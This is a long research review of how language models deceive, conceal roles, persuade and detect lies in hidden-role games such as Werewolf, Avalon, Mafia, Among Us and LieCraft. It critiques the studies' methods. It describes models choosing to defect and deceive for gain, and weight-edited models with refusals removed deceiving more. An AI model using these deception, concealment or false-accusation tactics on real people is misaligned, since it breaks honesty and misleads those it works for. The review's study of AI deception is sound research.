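A ReCon agent drafts a speech and then considers how listeners will take it. The agent in *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the listeners' beliefs and searches for the speech that would shift them most in its favour. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with a single night, one discussion and one vote. Each game has five players, including one werewolf. The village wins if the werewolf is among the players with the most votes, and otherwise the werewolf wins.

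The agent has four parts. A language model first reduces each statement to a few standard claims, each with a speaker, an action and a target. The seven possible actions are supporting a player, suspecting a player, and accusing a player of holding one of the five roles. For example, "I don't trust Dan, and I think Eve is the seer" becomes two claims.

A small neural network then takes all the claims so far as input and fills in a table B. The entry B[j, i] is the probability that player j thinks player i is the werewolf, and each player's row adds up to 1. The agent's own column is its second-order belief, since it holds everyone else's estimated suspicion of it. To train the network, Zhang and colleagues had language models play 5,300 games against each other and, after each speech, asked every player whom they suspected.

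The third part, the planner, tries out possible speeches. Each consists of up to three claims, plus a facial expression and a tone of voice, which the agent displays as text labels. The planner asks the network what the table would look like after each speech and gives the speech the score

R = −Σ B[j, i], summed over every player j other than the agent i.

The planner looks for the speech that leaves the least total suspicion on the agent. There are too many combinations of claims to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which makes 500 attempts and concentrates on openings that have scored well. A language model then turns the chosen claims into ordinary sentences.

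The score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true or which side the agent is on. A MultiMind villager plans its speeches the same way a MultiMind werewolf does, and neither gets credit for exposing anyone. Such planning can still help the village, because votes that don't go to innocent players are more likely to go to the werewolf.

The score is also only a rough guide to votes. Suppose one speech would leave each of the four listeners at 0.24, and another would leave one listener at 0.9 and the rest at 0. The totals are 0.96 and 0.9, so the planner chooses the second speech, even though it almost guarantees one vote against the agent and the first might produce none.

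Zhang and colleagues ran 400 games, drawing all five players at random from five kinds of agent. One baseline, ReAct, reasons in text before acting. The other three baselines come from an earlier study of the same game, which used reinforcement learning (RL) to guide an agent's choice of discussion tactics.

| Agent | Win rate as werewolf | Votes received as werewolf | Win rate as villager | Votes received as villager |
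|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.2% | 1.29 | 33.0% | 1.06 |
| Belief | 59.1% | 1.44 | 35.6% | 0.97 |
| LLM-instructed | 67.1% | 1.20 | 35.9% | 0.98 |
| RL-instructed | 57.5% | 1.32 | 37.2% | 0.83 |
| MultiMind | 70.9% | 1.05 | 44.4% | 0.83 |

MultiMind had the highest win rate in both roles. It beat ReAct's win rate by 12.7 percentage points as the werewolf and 11.4 as a villager, so the same planner helped liars and honest players by about the same amount. The werewolf result is less certain. MultiMind won 61 of its 86 games as the werewolf and the LLM-instructed agent won 55 of 82, a difference that could be due to chance. MultiMind played a villager 338 times, and its lead over ReAct in that role is less likely to be due to chance, though villagers in the same game win or lose together, so their results are not independent.

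In another set of games, every player on a team was the same kind of agent. MultiMind again did best on both sides but gained more as the village, which the authors attribute to coordination between identical villagers. A village team also has four MultiMind agents and a werewolf team only one, so a better agent improves more players on the village side.

The tests of individual components show the same imbalance. For each row below, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the agent and played it against ReAct for 50 games in each role.

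| Belief estimates from | Search method | Attempts | Wins as werewolf | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Tree search | 1,000 | 84% | 50% |
| Trained network | Tree search | 500 | 84% | 48% |
| Trained network | Tree search | 200 | 76% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tree search | 200 | 78% | 28% |
| Trained network | Breadth-first | 500 | 80% | 42% |
| Trained network | Random | 500 | 76% | 38% |
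| Trained network | Depth-first | 500 | 68% | 20% |

Cutting the search from 500 attempts to 200 lowered the village's win rate by 22 points and the werewolf's by 8. Replacing the trained network with a general language model barely changed the win rates, but it increased the time needed to make a plan from 4.4 seconds to more than ten minutes. Every version in the table models the listeners' beliefs in some way, so the tests show that a better search helps, but not how much of MultiMind's advantage comes from estimating beliefs rather than from planning a few clear claims before speaking.

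The researchers also removed the facial expressions and tones of voice. The network then predicted suspicion less accurately, and the agent won slightly less often, though it still won more than 60% of its games against each baseline.

Eight volunteers then played ten games each with four agents. For these games, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on recordings of people playing, and their software labelled the volunteers' expressions and voices. On average, a volunteer's vote went to a given MultiMind agent 19% of the time and to a ReAct agent 32% of the time. An equal split would have given each agent 25%. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, RL-instructed agents won 40.6% and the humans won 40.0%, so MultiMind was clearly ahead of only the weaker agents. It also drew fewer votes than the RL-instructed agent, which got 22%, but the difference is small for a sample of eight people.

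### A player who wants to look guilty

MultiMind assumes that every player wants to avoid suspicion, which is true in ordinary Werewolf. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote them out. When the Jester wins, the villagers and the werewolves both lose.

Mittal argues that ordinary Werewolf is a poor test of theory of mind. A villager who always votes for the most suspicious player will often vote for a werewolf without having to think about what anybody wants. With a Jester in the game, a player can look guilty because they are a werewolf lying badly or a Jester acting well. Villagers should vote out the werewolf and leave the Jester alone.

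Each game had ten players: six villagers, a doctor who can protect one player a night, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the seer, whose findings would have given the villagers more reliable evidence than suspicion. After each statement, every other player rated how suspicious it was from 0 to 1, and the program kept a running score in which the new rating counted for 70% and the previous score for 30%. The same model played every role in a game. In half the games, the model wrote down lessons after playing the Jester and read them before its next game in that role.

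| Model | Jester lessons | Jester wins | Villager wins | Werewolf wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Off | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | On | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | On | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Off | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | On | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The single Jester won 33 of the 60 games, and the two werewolves won 5. With GPT-4.1, the werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games, which immediately lost them the game. In 6 more, they wasted a night kill on the Jester, and the villagers won. Their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

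As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and ran 11 games on GPT-4.1. The villagers won all of them, compared with 35% of comparable games with a Jester. Mittal concludes that the villagers won the two-sided game by following suspicion, since they lost so often once the most suspicious player was no longer reliably a werewolf. The control also shows how badly GPT-4.1 lies as a werewolf. Across the main games, werewolves trying to look innocent and Jesters trying to look guilty both had suspicion scores of about 0.65 to 0.81, while villagers and doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.51.

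Mittal interprets every Jester win as a failure of theory of mind by both the villagers and the werewolves. That seems too harsh on the villagers. If two werewolves and a Jester look equally guilty, a vote for any of them has a two-in-three chance of hitting a werewolf. A villager who understands the Jester might still take that chance, because the werewolves kill someone each night the village delays.

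Unlike the villagers, the werewolves know who both werewolves are, so to them any other player who looks guilty is either the Jester or an unlucky villager. A werewolf who thinks about why a player is making no effort to look innocent should vote for someone else. This requires modeling the player's aims. Tracking what everyone believes, as MultiMind tries to do, wouldn't be enough, because an accurate table of suspicions would show the Jester as the obvious person to vote out.

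Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts from each surviving player's position and guess the hidden roles. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, no better than random guessing among the four roles, and did no better from the werewolves' position. Mittal takes this to mean that the transcripts contain no sign of who the Jester is, but the result shows only that one model couldn't find any. If there was none, the werewolves could not have identified the Jester from the discussion, and their mistake was to vote for a risky target.

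The lessons the models wrote for themselves are the most direct evidence of reasoning about different audiences. A Jester has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without the werewolves realising what is going on. Mittal sorted 141 lessons by how much they took other players' views into account. The simplest were bare instructions, some referred to how others would see the Jester, and the most sophisticated distinguished between being mistaken for a werewolf and being mistaken for a villager. For example, one DeepSeek lesson was to vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf, but only after the village had voted out its main suspect, because doing so earlier might look like villager behaviour.

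DeepSeek wrote 8 lessons of this most sophisticated kind out of 52, GPT-4.1 wrote 2 out of 42, and Llama wrote none out of 47. DeepSeek's Jester also improved the most, from 3 wins in 10 to 7. Mittal connects the two, but there are only three models, and ten games per condition leave wide margins of error. GPT-4.1's Jester won slightly less often with lessons in the main games, but when Mittal reran it with about 30 games per condition and shuffled the roles among the player names, its win rate rose from 62.5% to 93.3%. That is a gain of about 31 percentage points, compared with DeepSeek's 40, even though hardly any of GPT-4.1's lessons distinguished between audiences. The lessons are also a generous test, because the models wrote them after the game, when they already knew how the others had voted.

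## What counts as lying successfully

Papers on hidden-role games use "deception" for several different goals and measure it in ways that need not agree. A werewolf succeeds by avoiding the other players' suspicion, Mittal's Jester by attracting it, and Merlin by keeping one particular opponent from noticing that his information is true. When researchers report that a model has become a better liar, they may mean that its role was harder to guess, that it made more false statements, that other players came to believe what it wanted them to, or that it won more games on the evil side.

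### Four things called deception

- **Concealing a role.** Other players can't tell which side the player is on. Silence may be enough.
- **Making a false statement.** The player says something that it believes to be false, whether or not anybody is taken in.
- **Changing a belief.** A listener comes to believe something that suits the speaker, because of what the speaker said or did.
- **Winning as the evil side.** The werewolves, mafia or impostors meet the game's victory condition by whatever route.

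A change of belief is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a successful lie. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with what the listener would have believed without the lie. In the worked example, B and C's quest fails with one failure card, and the card alone raises A's suspicion of B from 0.5 to 0.57. Suppose that B then blames C, and A's suspicion of B falls to 0.52. The lie lowered suspicion by 0.05, but comparing A's beliefs before the quest and after the speech would show a rise, as if the lie had failed. If B instead holds back the failure card, A's suspicion falls to 0.30 before B speaks, and the same comparison could make a useless speech look successful.

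In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) asks players in the AmongUs-X benchmark for their suspicions immediately before and after a discussion. This separates the effect of the discussion from that of earlier events, but it doesn't separate the effect of the liar's speech from that of everyone else's. To isolate the lie's effect, a researcher would have to replay the same moment with and without it. Karpov and colleagues came close by replaying Mafia games, but they compared who won, not what the listeners believed.

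### Cases that separate them

| Case | Conceals a role | States a falsehood | Changes a belief | Wins as the evil side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor hides until time runs out | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An impostor says something true in order to mislead | If it works | No | If it works | Not necessarily |
| Merlin hints at what he knows without giving himself away | Yes | No | Yes, but his hints are true | No |
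| A werewolf lies, the village votes it out, and its partner wins | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The impostor in the first row can win because some versions of Among Us have a time limit. In Mirakhor's games, the impostors win if at least one of them is alive and the crew still has tasks to do after 20 to 40 steps, depending on the set-up. Mirakhor points out that an impostor who hides until then wins without deceiving anyone. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the game built inside Minecraft for agents that can see. Impostors restricted to a first-person view killed nobody in ten games but still won one because time ran out. The rules in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) have no time limit, so an impostor who only hid would probably lose once the crew finished its tasks.

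True statements can mislead. Milkowski and Weninger give the example of an impostor who says it was near a room but "didn't really see what happened". An evil player can also truthfully accuse its own partner to win the good side's trust. Counting only falsehoods misses such statements, while counting everything an evil player says as a lie overcounts deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids these errors by labelling each Among Us statement for both the speaker's role and whether it contains a falsehood. The dataset includes 1,616 impostor statements with no falsehood, but the researchers obtained 1,303 of them by instructing the model to tell only the truth or to confess. A confession and a misleading truth therefore get the same labels, although they have opposite effects on a listener.

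*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) judges whether a statement is false by what the speaker knew. If a seer truthfully reports a player's card, not knowing that someone has since swapped it, the report still counts as true. This sensibly separates lies from mistakes. But the same rules label "I feel like Laura is suspicious" as neutral because it is an opinion. A werewolf who says this while knowing that Laura is a villager is lying about its own opinion, and accusations like this are among the most useful things a werewolf can say.

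In Avalon, the good side needs concealment too, because Merlin has to change his allies' beliefs without changing what the Assassin believes about him. The Assassin will sometimes name him by luck, so his concealment is best measured by how much more often than chance the Assassin names him.

Some measures would count Merlin's silence as deception. Mittal asks speakers to rate their own deceptiveness, and counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as deceptive. By that standard, a doctor who hides its role to avoid being killed and a werewolf who hides its own are both being deceptive. In *WOLF* (2025), players labelled 69.4% of their own statements deceptive, and honest seers and doctors drew suspicion for holding back. A high rate of measured deception may therefore include a lot of cases where good players sensibly withheld information.

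### Hiding from a judge

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tested concealment by having one language model look for others. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, and compared these with 28 human games from an earlier study that recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To make the conversations more alike, they let the agents speak at any time by repeatedly prompting each one to either send a message or wait.

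The researchers then gave GPT-4-Turbo each transcript up to the end of a particular day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and asked it to identify the two mafia players. They counted everything a mafia player said as a lie, and a lower detection rate as better lying. The table gives the share of transcripts in which GPT-4-Turbo was right.

| Transcript up to | At least one mafia, GPT-4o games | At least one mafia, human games | Both mafia, GPT-4o games | Both mafia, human games |
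|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% | 62.5% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| All days | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guess | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models lie better than people do on every day of the game. The day 4 figures show the opposite, though they come from only nine GPT-4o games and eight human ones. The overall difference is also small enough to be due to chance. The judge found at least one mafia member in 58 of 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 51 of 87 human ones, but these totals count each game up to four times, once per day. Part of the gap arises because the human games had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier. The judge's advantage over random guessing was 14.5 percentage points on GPT-4o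 games and 18.3 on human games.

The average GPT-4o message was 110 words long, and the average human message was six. Multiplied by the number of messages, that comes to about 29,500 words in a GPT-4o game and 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues considered whether so much text had confused the judge, and argued that it hadn't, because accuracy rose with each extra day. But each day also adds evidence from votes and deaths, so the judge could have improved despite the length. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which studies how models' wording differs by role in Chinese Werewolf, adjusts for text length and for which model wrote the text, while Kao and colleagues adjust for neither.

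GPT-4-Turbo is also a weak judge by current standards. OpenAI introduced it in 2023, before GPT-4o, the model whose lies it had to detect. In one game it correctly named River as mafia but also named Elliot, who was innocent, partly because Elliot had accused and voted against River. Mafia players rarely do this to each other, as the paper notes, so it should have made the pair less likely. The paper attributes the mistake to how well the mafia blended in, but it looks more like poor reasoning by the judge. A stronger judge might find the mafia more easily in both sets of games, and might not find the GPT-4o players harder to catch.

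The experiment measures how well the mafia hide their role from one outside reader, not whether the other players believed anything the mafia told them. It also gives the models an advantage that has little to do with lying, since all ten players in a GPT-4o game write in the same style.

### The wording of deceptive talk

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Meta's Llama 3.2, and had Google's Gemini classify what the players said in meetings. In almost every statement, a player was trying to get others to do something, such as check a particular room. Factual claims, including alibis and denials, made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of the crew's.

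They then sorted deceptive statements into three kinds. Falsification is saying something known to be false, such as claiming to have been in Medbay all along. Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact, as when an impostor says it finished its tasks quickly but doesn't mention the kill. Equivocation is vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being strictly false. Equivocation accounted for 91.2% of deceptive statements, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%. The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify.

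None of the three kinds of deceptive talk reliably helped anyone win. The mix was much the same in winning and losing games (p = 0.22), and when the researchers predicted the result from the number of statements of each kind, equivocation had an odds ratio of 1.00, meaning no effect. Games with more ejections had more equivocation (a correlation of about 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as impostors becoming more evasive under pressure. Games with more ejections may also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

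The labels are reasonably consistent. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with the human coders 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed 73% of the time. But vague language isn't necessarily strategic. Equivocation was the most common category for crewmates as well as impostors, and crewmates usually have no reason to mislead. The paper suggests that safety training, which discourages outright falsehoods, may push models towards hedging. The low rate of concealment may also come from the method, because a classifier can recognise that "I finished my tasks quickly" conceals a kill only if it also has a record of the kill.

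Ahn and colleagues found nearly the reverse, using the same theory of deceptive communication. They defined 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, from inventing an alibi to stalking a victim, and used a language model to label the behaviour of six models playing as impostors. Falsification made up more than 90% of each model's verbal deception. Some of the difference probably comes from the models, since Llama 3.2 is much weaker than most of those Ahn and colleagues used, but some must come from the categories. Ahn and colleagues treat a counter-accusation as falsification, and it was the most common verbal behaviour in their first set of games, so a coder who classified counter-accusations differently would find far fewer lies.

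Ahn and colleagues also counted deceptive actions, which a study of wording leaves out. The three models that won most often as impostors pretended to do a crewmate's task about 12.6 times a game, and the three that won least often did so about 1.9 times. The comparison covers only six models, so it is limited evidence that acting innocent works. Across 192 earlier games with just two models, pretending to do tasks was almost uncorrelated with winning (−0.07). The actions most strongly associated with winning in those games were killing when no witness was near and fleeing afterwards. Impostors who kill more often have more chances to do both, and killing is how impostors win. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label deception may just be competent play.

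Neither study asked the listeners what they believed. Milkowski and Weninger found no relationship between wording and winning, but that doesn't show that the lies failed. An impostor can persuade the crew not to eject it and still lose because the crew finishes its tasks.

### Models that choose whether to lie

An agent that draws the werewolf card has to deceive or play badly, so we can learn little from its lies about whether it would deceive if it had a choice. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose their own side. At the start of each of three missions, five players secretly decide to be cooperators or defectors, and the defectors learn what everyone chose. Over up to five rounds, the players secretly play cards that help or harm the mission, see the shuffled results, and talk. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote. Defectors earn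 a bonus for playing enough harmful cards, unless the cooperators correctly accuse one of them.

Honest players sometimes have no helpful card to play, which gives defectors an excuse. Even five cooperators playing perfectly would put down three harmful cards, enough for one defector's bonus, in about 9% of missions. The designers also set the rewards so that a defector could expect to score 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, to compensate for the risk.

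The game comes in ten themes with the same mechanics. In the insurance theme, for example, defectors try to deny as many claims as possible for profit. The criminal theme reverses the ethics, since cooperators are trying to complete a criminal job and defecting means going along with undercover police. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate in five of the themes, and their average over all ten themes.

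| Model | Finance | Fantasy | Insurance | Criminal | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 76% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 12% | 95% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 42% | 80% | 97% | 29% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 85% | 100% | 12% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 16% | 22% | 20% |

The theme strongly affects how often models cooperate, and the effect varies by model. Qwen2.5 nearly always defected in the fantasy theme and seldom did elsewhere. Gemma 3 27B cooperated in fantasy and defected in policing. Across all 12 models, average cooperation was lowest in finance, at 54%, and highest in insurance, at 86%, even though players in both themes have an incentive to profit at other people's expense. A model's willingness to deceive in Avalon is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in another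 setting, even one with the same rules.

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. There is very little evidence of this for Claude, which cooperated at least 98% of the time in every theme except fantasy and criminal, and in the criminal theme defecting is arguably the ethical choice. Defection rates also reflect both willingness to deceive and understanding of the scoring, since a player who cares only about points should usually defect. Multiplying every reward by ten made little difference to most of the open models' choices. Either a principled or a calculating player would be expected to respond this way, because the relative rewards stay the same.

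The researchers measured skill by how often defectors outscored cooperators. The rate ranged from roughly 20% to 45%, and Claude's was the highest. But if Claude defected about 5% of the time, the minimum of 30 games per theme would give it only about 50 missions as a defector, mostly in two themes. Models that accused more accurately also tended to do better as defectors, perhaps because both require a general grasp of the game. Outscoring the cooperators depends partly on avoiding accusation, so this rate is closer to a measure of concealment than a plain win rate is, but it also reflects skill at choosing cards.

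GPT-4o also sorted the defectors' speech before each accusation into false statements, omissions, blame-shifting and influence (attempts to steer the other players). Influence was the main category for nine of the 12 models. Ten of the 12 had no successful deceptive speech in the false-statement category, yet the paper says that all the models "outright lie". Both may be true, because a defector who blames someone it knows to be a cooperator is making a false accusation. For both Gemma models, all the successful deceptive speech was blame-shifting. As in the Among Us studies, how much lying a researcher finds depends on how false accusations are classified.

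A model can also become more willing to deceive but worse at it. Olson and colleagues tested versions of the open models whose weights had been edited so that they no longer refused requests. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the edited Qwen and Llama models changed less. The edited models used more falsehoods and omissions but were worse at achieving their goals. Whether they count as better deceivers than the originals therefore depends on whether a study counts lies or wins.

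### AI agents on human evil teams

Language models beat people at concealment in Kao and colleagues' comparison, but they did badly when they had to deceive people directly in *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis. Human participants played Avalon online under three randomly assigned conditions that varied the number of AI agents on the evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams that paired a human with an AI agent did worst. The abstract gives no win rates or number of games, so the size of the difference and the strength of the evidence are unclear.

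In the thesis, the good side included people who were trying to win, which is an important advantage over having a judge read transcripts. But the main result still measures winning, which in Avalon also depends on how well the evil team coordinates. For example, two evil players on the same quest may both play failure cards and expose themselves. The mixed teams could have done poorly because the human and the AI agent misread each other's plans, not because their lies were unconvincing.

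People may also have noticed which players were machines. If AI agents appeared only on the evil side, anyone who recognised one from its writing would have found an evil player without detecting a lie. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't use that clue in Kao and colleagues' games, because the players in each game were either all people or all copies of GPT-4o.

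## Detecting lies and resisting false accusations

Researchers use "detection" for three skills: identifying an evil player, spotting a false statement, and resisting a liar's persuasion. An agent can be good at one and bad at the others, and a belief module could improve one without affecting the rest.

### Right verdicts without lie detection

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game of Werewolf in which the seer said that Kathleen and Laura looked suspicious because they were pushing the village to target Shirley. The other three villagers, all run by the same trained model as the seer, repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. The vote was correct, but three of the four had only copied the seer, who happened to be honest.

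The same habit helped the evil side in Chameleon, a game the model had not trained on. In this game, one player, the Chameleon, has to hide that they don't know a word the other players, the citizens, know. When the model played the Chameleon, it repeated a citizen's clue and a citizen's accusation, and all five players voted for an innocent citizen.

Refusing to believe an accusation isn't a reliable sign of skill either. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a very small version of Mafia, and in one game three players are left after the first night. Bob, the detective, truthfully reports that Alice is the mafioso. Diana, a villager, says she doesn't trust quick claims without proof and votes against Bob. Each player gets one vote, the tie-breaker happens to pick Alice, and the town wins. Diana rejected a true accusation, but the game would still count as a success in her win rate.

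Spotting false statements also catches only some deception. Deception in the Among Us games that Milkowski and Weninger studied was mostly equivocation, so a perfect detector of falsehoods would have missed nearly all of it.

### Spotting false statements

Models have done poorly at judging single statements. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon between humans as true or deceptive, with and without the preceding conversation. Of these messages, 18% were deceptive. Including the conversation raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%, which they present as a large improvement.

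This is hardly an improvement, because a program that called every message true would be 82% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on true and deceptive messages, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. By that measure, the model went from 52.0% to 52.5%. The conversation mostly led it to answer "true" more often, and it got worse at recognising deceptive messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, but accuracy on this task may be limited for any model, since the researchers say they had trouble labelling the messages themselves.

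*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* reports similar trouble for 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Each model had to label statements true, false or neutral. Most chose "neutral" very often, which is right for most table talk but not for the claims that decide a game. When players declared their identity, the models' average accuracy was 15.7% in games between novices and 25.3% in games between experienced players. On the novices' games, Llama 3 8B scored highest on statements that were either true or false, at 68.5%, but it didn't label any of the false ones correctly. It scored well because most of these statements were true.

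The same researchers tried a belief module, a "memory board" that the model updates after each round with every player's claimed role, actions, known facts and reactions. It raised accuracy on the true and false statements by 2.3 percentage points for both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL. The published percentages fit a set of 127 statements, so the gain was about three statements for each model. Removing the conversation history lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 26 points, so having the evidence mattered much more than keeping structured notes on what everyone believed.

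Guessing a speaker's side from one message looks easier. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, five language models guessed the speaker's side from single statements in Chinese Werewolf games between other models. They first saw two labelled examples per side from the model that wrote the statement. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers warn that this isn't lie detection, because they never checked whether any statement was true. A judge may only be learning one model's verbal habits. For example, wolves used more words of emotional emphasis than villagers, but nearly all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too").

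### How an accusation moves a listener

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured listeners' beliefs before and after single accusations in Werewolf. Language models played 200 seven-player games, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of these and agreed with Claude on 144.

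For each message, Yang and colleagues put a model in the position of a surviving village player and gave it everything that player had seen. The model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the accusation along with its earlier ratings and reported how far its belief about each player had moved, again from −3 to +3. They ran 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two.

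Before a direct accusation, larger models were better at distinguishing wolves from villagers. On average, models of up to 4 billion parameters rated true wolves 0.80 higher than true villagers, and models above 10 billion rated them about 1.3 higher. After the accusation, models usually became more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the accuser, so a wolf who accused a villager benefited from both changes.

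The change in the model's suspicion of the target depended on whether the model already trusted the accuser. The table gives the average change, where a positive number means the model moved towards believing the accusation.

| Model size (parameters) | Trusted villager accuses | Trusted wolf accuses | Distrusted villager accuses | Distrusted wolf accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
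| 5 to 9 billion | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 29 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion and above | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| All 40 open configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

Accusations from a trusted wolf shifted the models about as much as accusations from a trusted villager (0.96 against 0.94). Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from people they trust without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or lying, but the similar shifts alone don't establish this. A model that trusts a wolf as much as a villager has no reason to treat their accusations differently, and its mistake was to trust the wolf. Showing that the models were too credulous would require comparing the size of the shift with how often trusted accusers are right.

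The shifts for distrusted accusers are easier to judge, because a rational listener should often become less suspicious of the target. Suppose a villager is certain that the accuser is a fellow villager. Two of the other five players are then wolves, so the target starts with a 0.4 chance of being one. If villagers are twice as likely to accuse any given wolf as any given villager, the accusation raises this to (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) = 0.57. If the listener is instead certain that the accuser is a wolf, only one of the other five is a wolf, and the target starts at 0.2. If a wolf is half as likely to accuse its partner as any given villager, the accusation is mild evidence that the target is innocent, lowering the chance to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11.

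Most small models wrongly drifted towards believing the accusation. Open models of at least 30 billion parameters moved slightly away from it (−0.12) and became more suspicious of the wolf who had made it (+0.47).

The main study covers only open models, but an appendix adds a preliminary run on six closed ones: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models separated wolves from villagers by 2.01 points, much more than the open models did. Across all levels of trust, a direct accusation from a wolf lowered their suspicion of the target by 0.13, while one from a villager raised it by 0.52. Accusations from wolves they trusted still raised it by 0.81, so even these models could be misled by liars they trusted.

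Their distrust could also do harm. When a closed model wrongly distrusted a villager, as Diana did with Bob, the villager's accusation lowered the model's suspicion of the target by 0.46 and raised its suspicion of the villager by 1.14. An accusation from a distrusted wolf raised suspicion of the wolf by less, 0.87. A model that discounts accusations according to its trust in the accuser resists liars only as well as it identifies them, and an honest player under suspicion can make things worse by accusing someone. However, Yang and colleagues describe the run as preliminary and give no confidence intervals for the closed models.

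The researchers showed each model its earlier ratings to isolate the effect of the accusation, but they acknowledge that this may anchor the model to its first answer. They did not run a version without the earlier ratings, so we also can't tell whether writing down one's suspicions before an accusation makes the accusation easier to resist. They describe the models that played the games as a separate group from the models they evaluated, but six of the seven players appear in both lists, so some models judged speeches that they or their copies had written. The models also only reported shifts in belief and never had to vote.

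### Training a detector on annotated games

Saad and colleagues tried to improve detection by training a model on examples of belief reasoning. They argue that a deceiver reasons one order above its target, so a detector should consider both what a suspect believes and what the suspect wants the detector to believe. Their corpus, AVCORP, contains 5,000 utterances from 1,000 rounds across 250 games of five-player Avalon without special roles.

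The games were synthetic. A program fixed the roles and quest results and generated the teams and votes, and every proposed team passed. Language models then wrote what four of the players said after each quest, following a tactic and skill level assigned to each speaker. The 37 tactics are classified by how the speaker treats the truth (from openly sharing it to asserting the opposite) and by social goal (cooperative, defensive, opportunistic or adversarial). For example, "evidence sharing" is cooperative, while "gaslighting" and "hard lying" are adversarial.

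The fifth player is the Investigator. Its reasoning trace for each round contains first-order and second-order beliefs, the best case for each player being good and for each being evil, a level of suspicion, a public statement, and a list of suspects. GPT-5.4 wrote each trace twice, once with the adapted ReCon prompt and once with a version of ReAct, and a Claude model picked the better one as the reference.

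The reference traces end by correctly naming both evil players in 233 of the 250 games. Quest results alone identify the pair in only 12 games. In the other 238, picking at random among the pairs consistent with the quest results would be right 28.9% of the time, while the reference traces are right 92.9% of the time. Saad and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the dialogue.

This figure should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the dialogue may reveal more than real conversation would, because only good players can use cooperative tactics, and only evil players can use opportunistic or adversarial ones. About 86% of the assigned tactics are exclusive to one side, so a reader who recognises the tactic knows the role. Second, the Claude judge could see the true roles and used them to break ties, which occurred in 79.1% of pairs. Picking the more accurate of two traces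 raises accuracy even if neither is especially good. But two people who didn't know the roles chose the same trace as the judge in 77 and 78 of 79 ties, so the better trace was usually recognisable from its reasoning.

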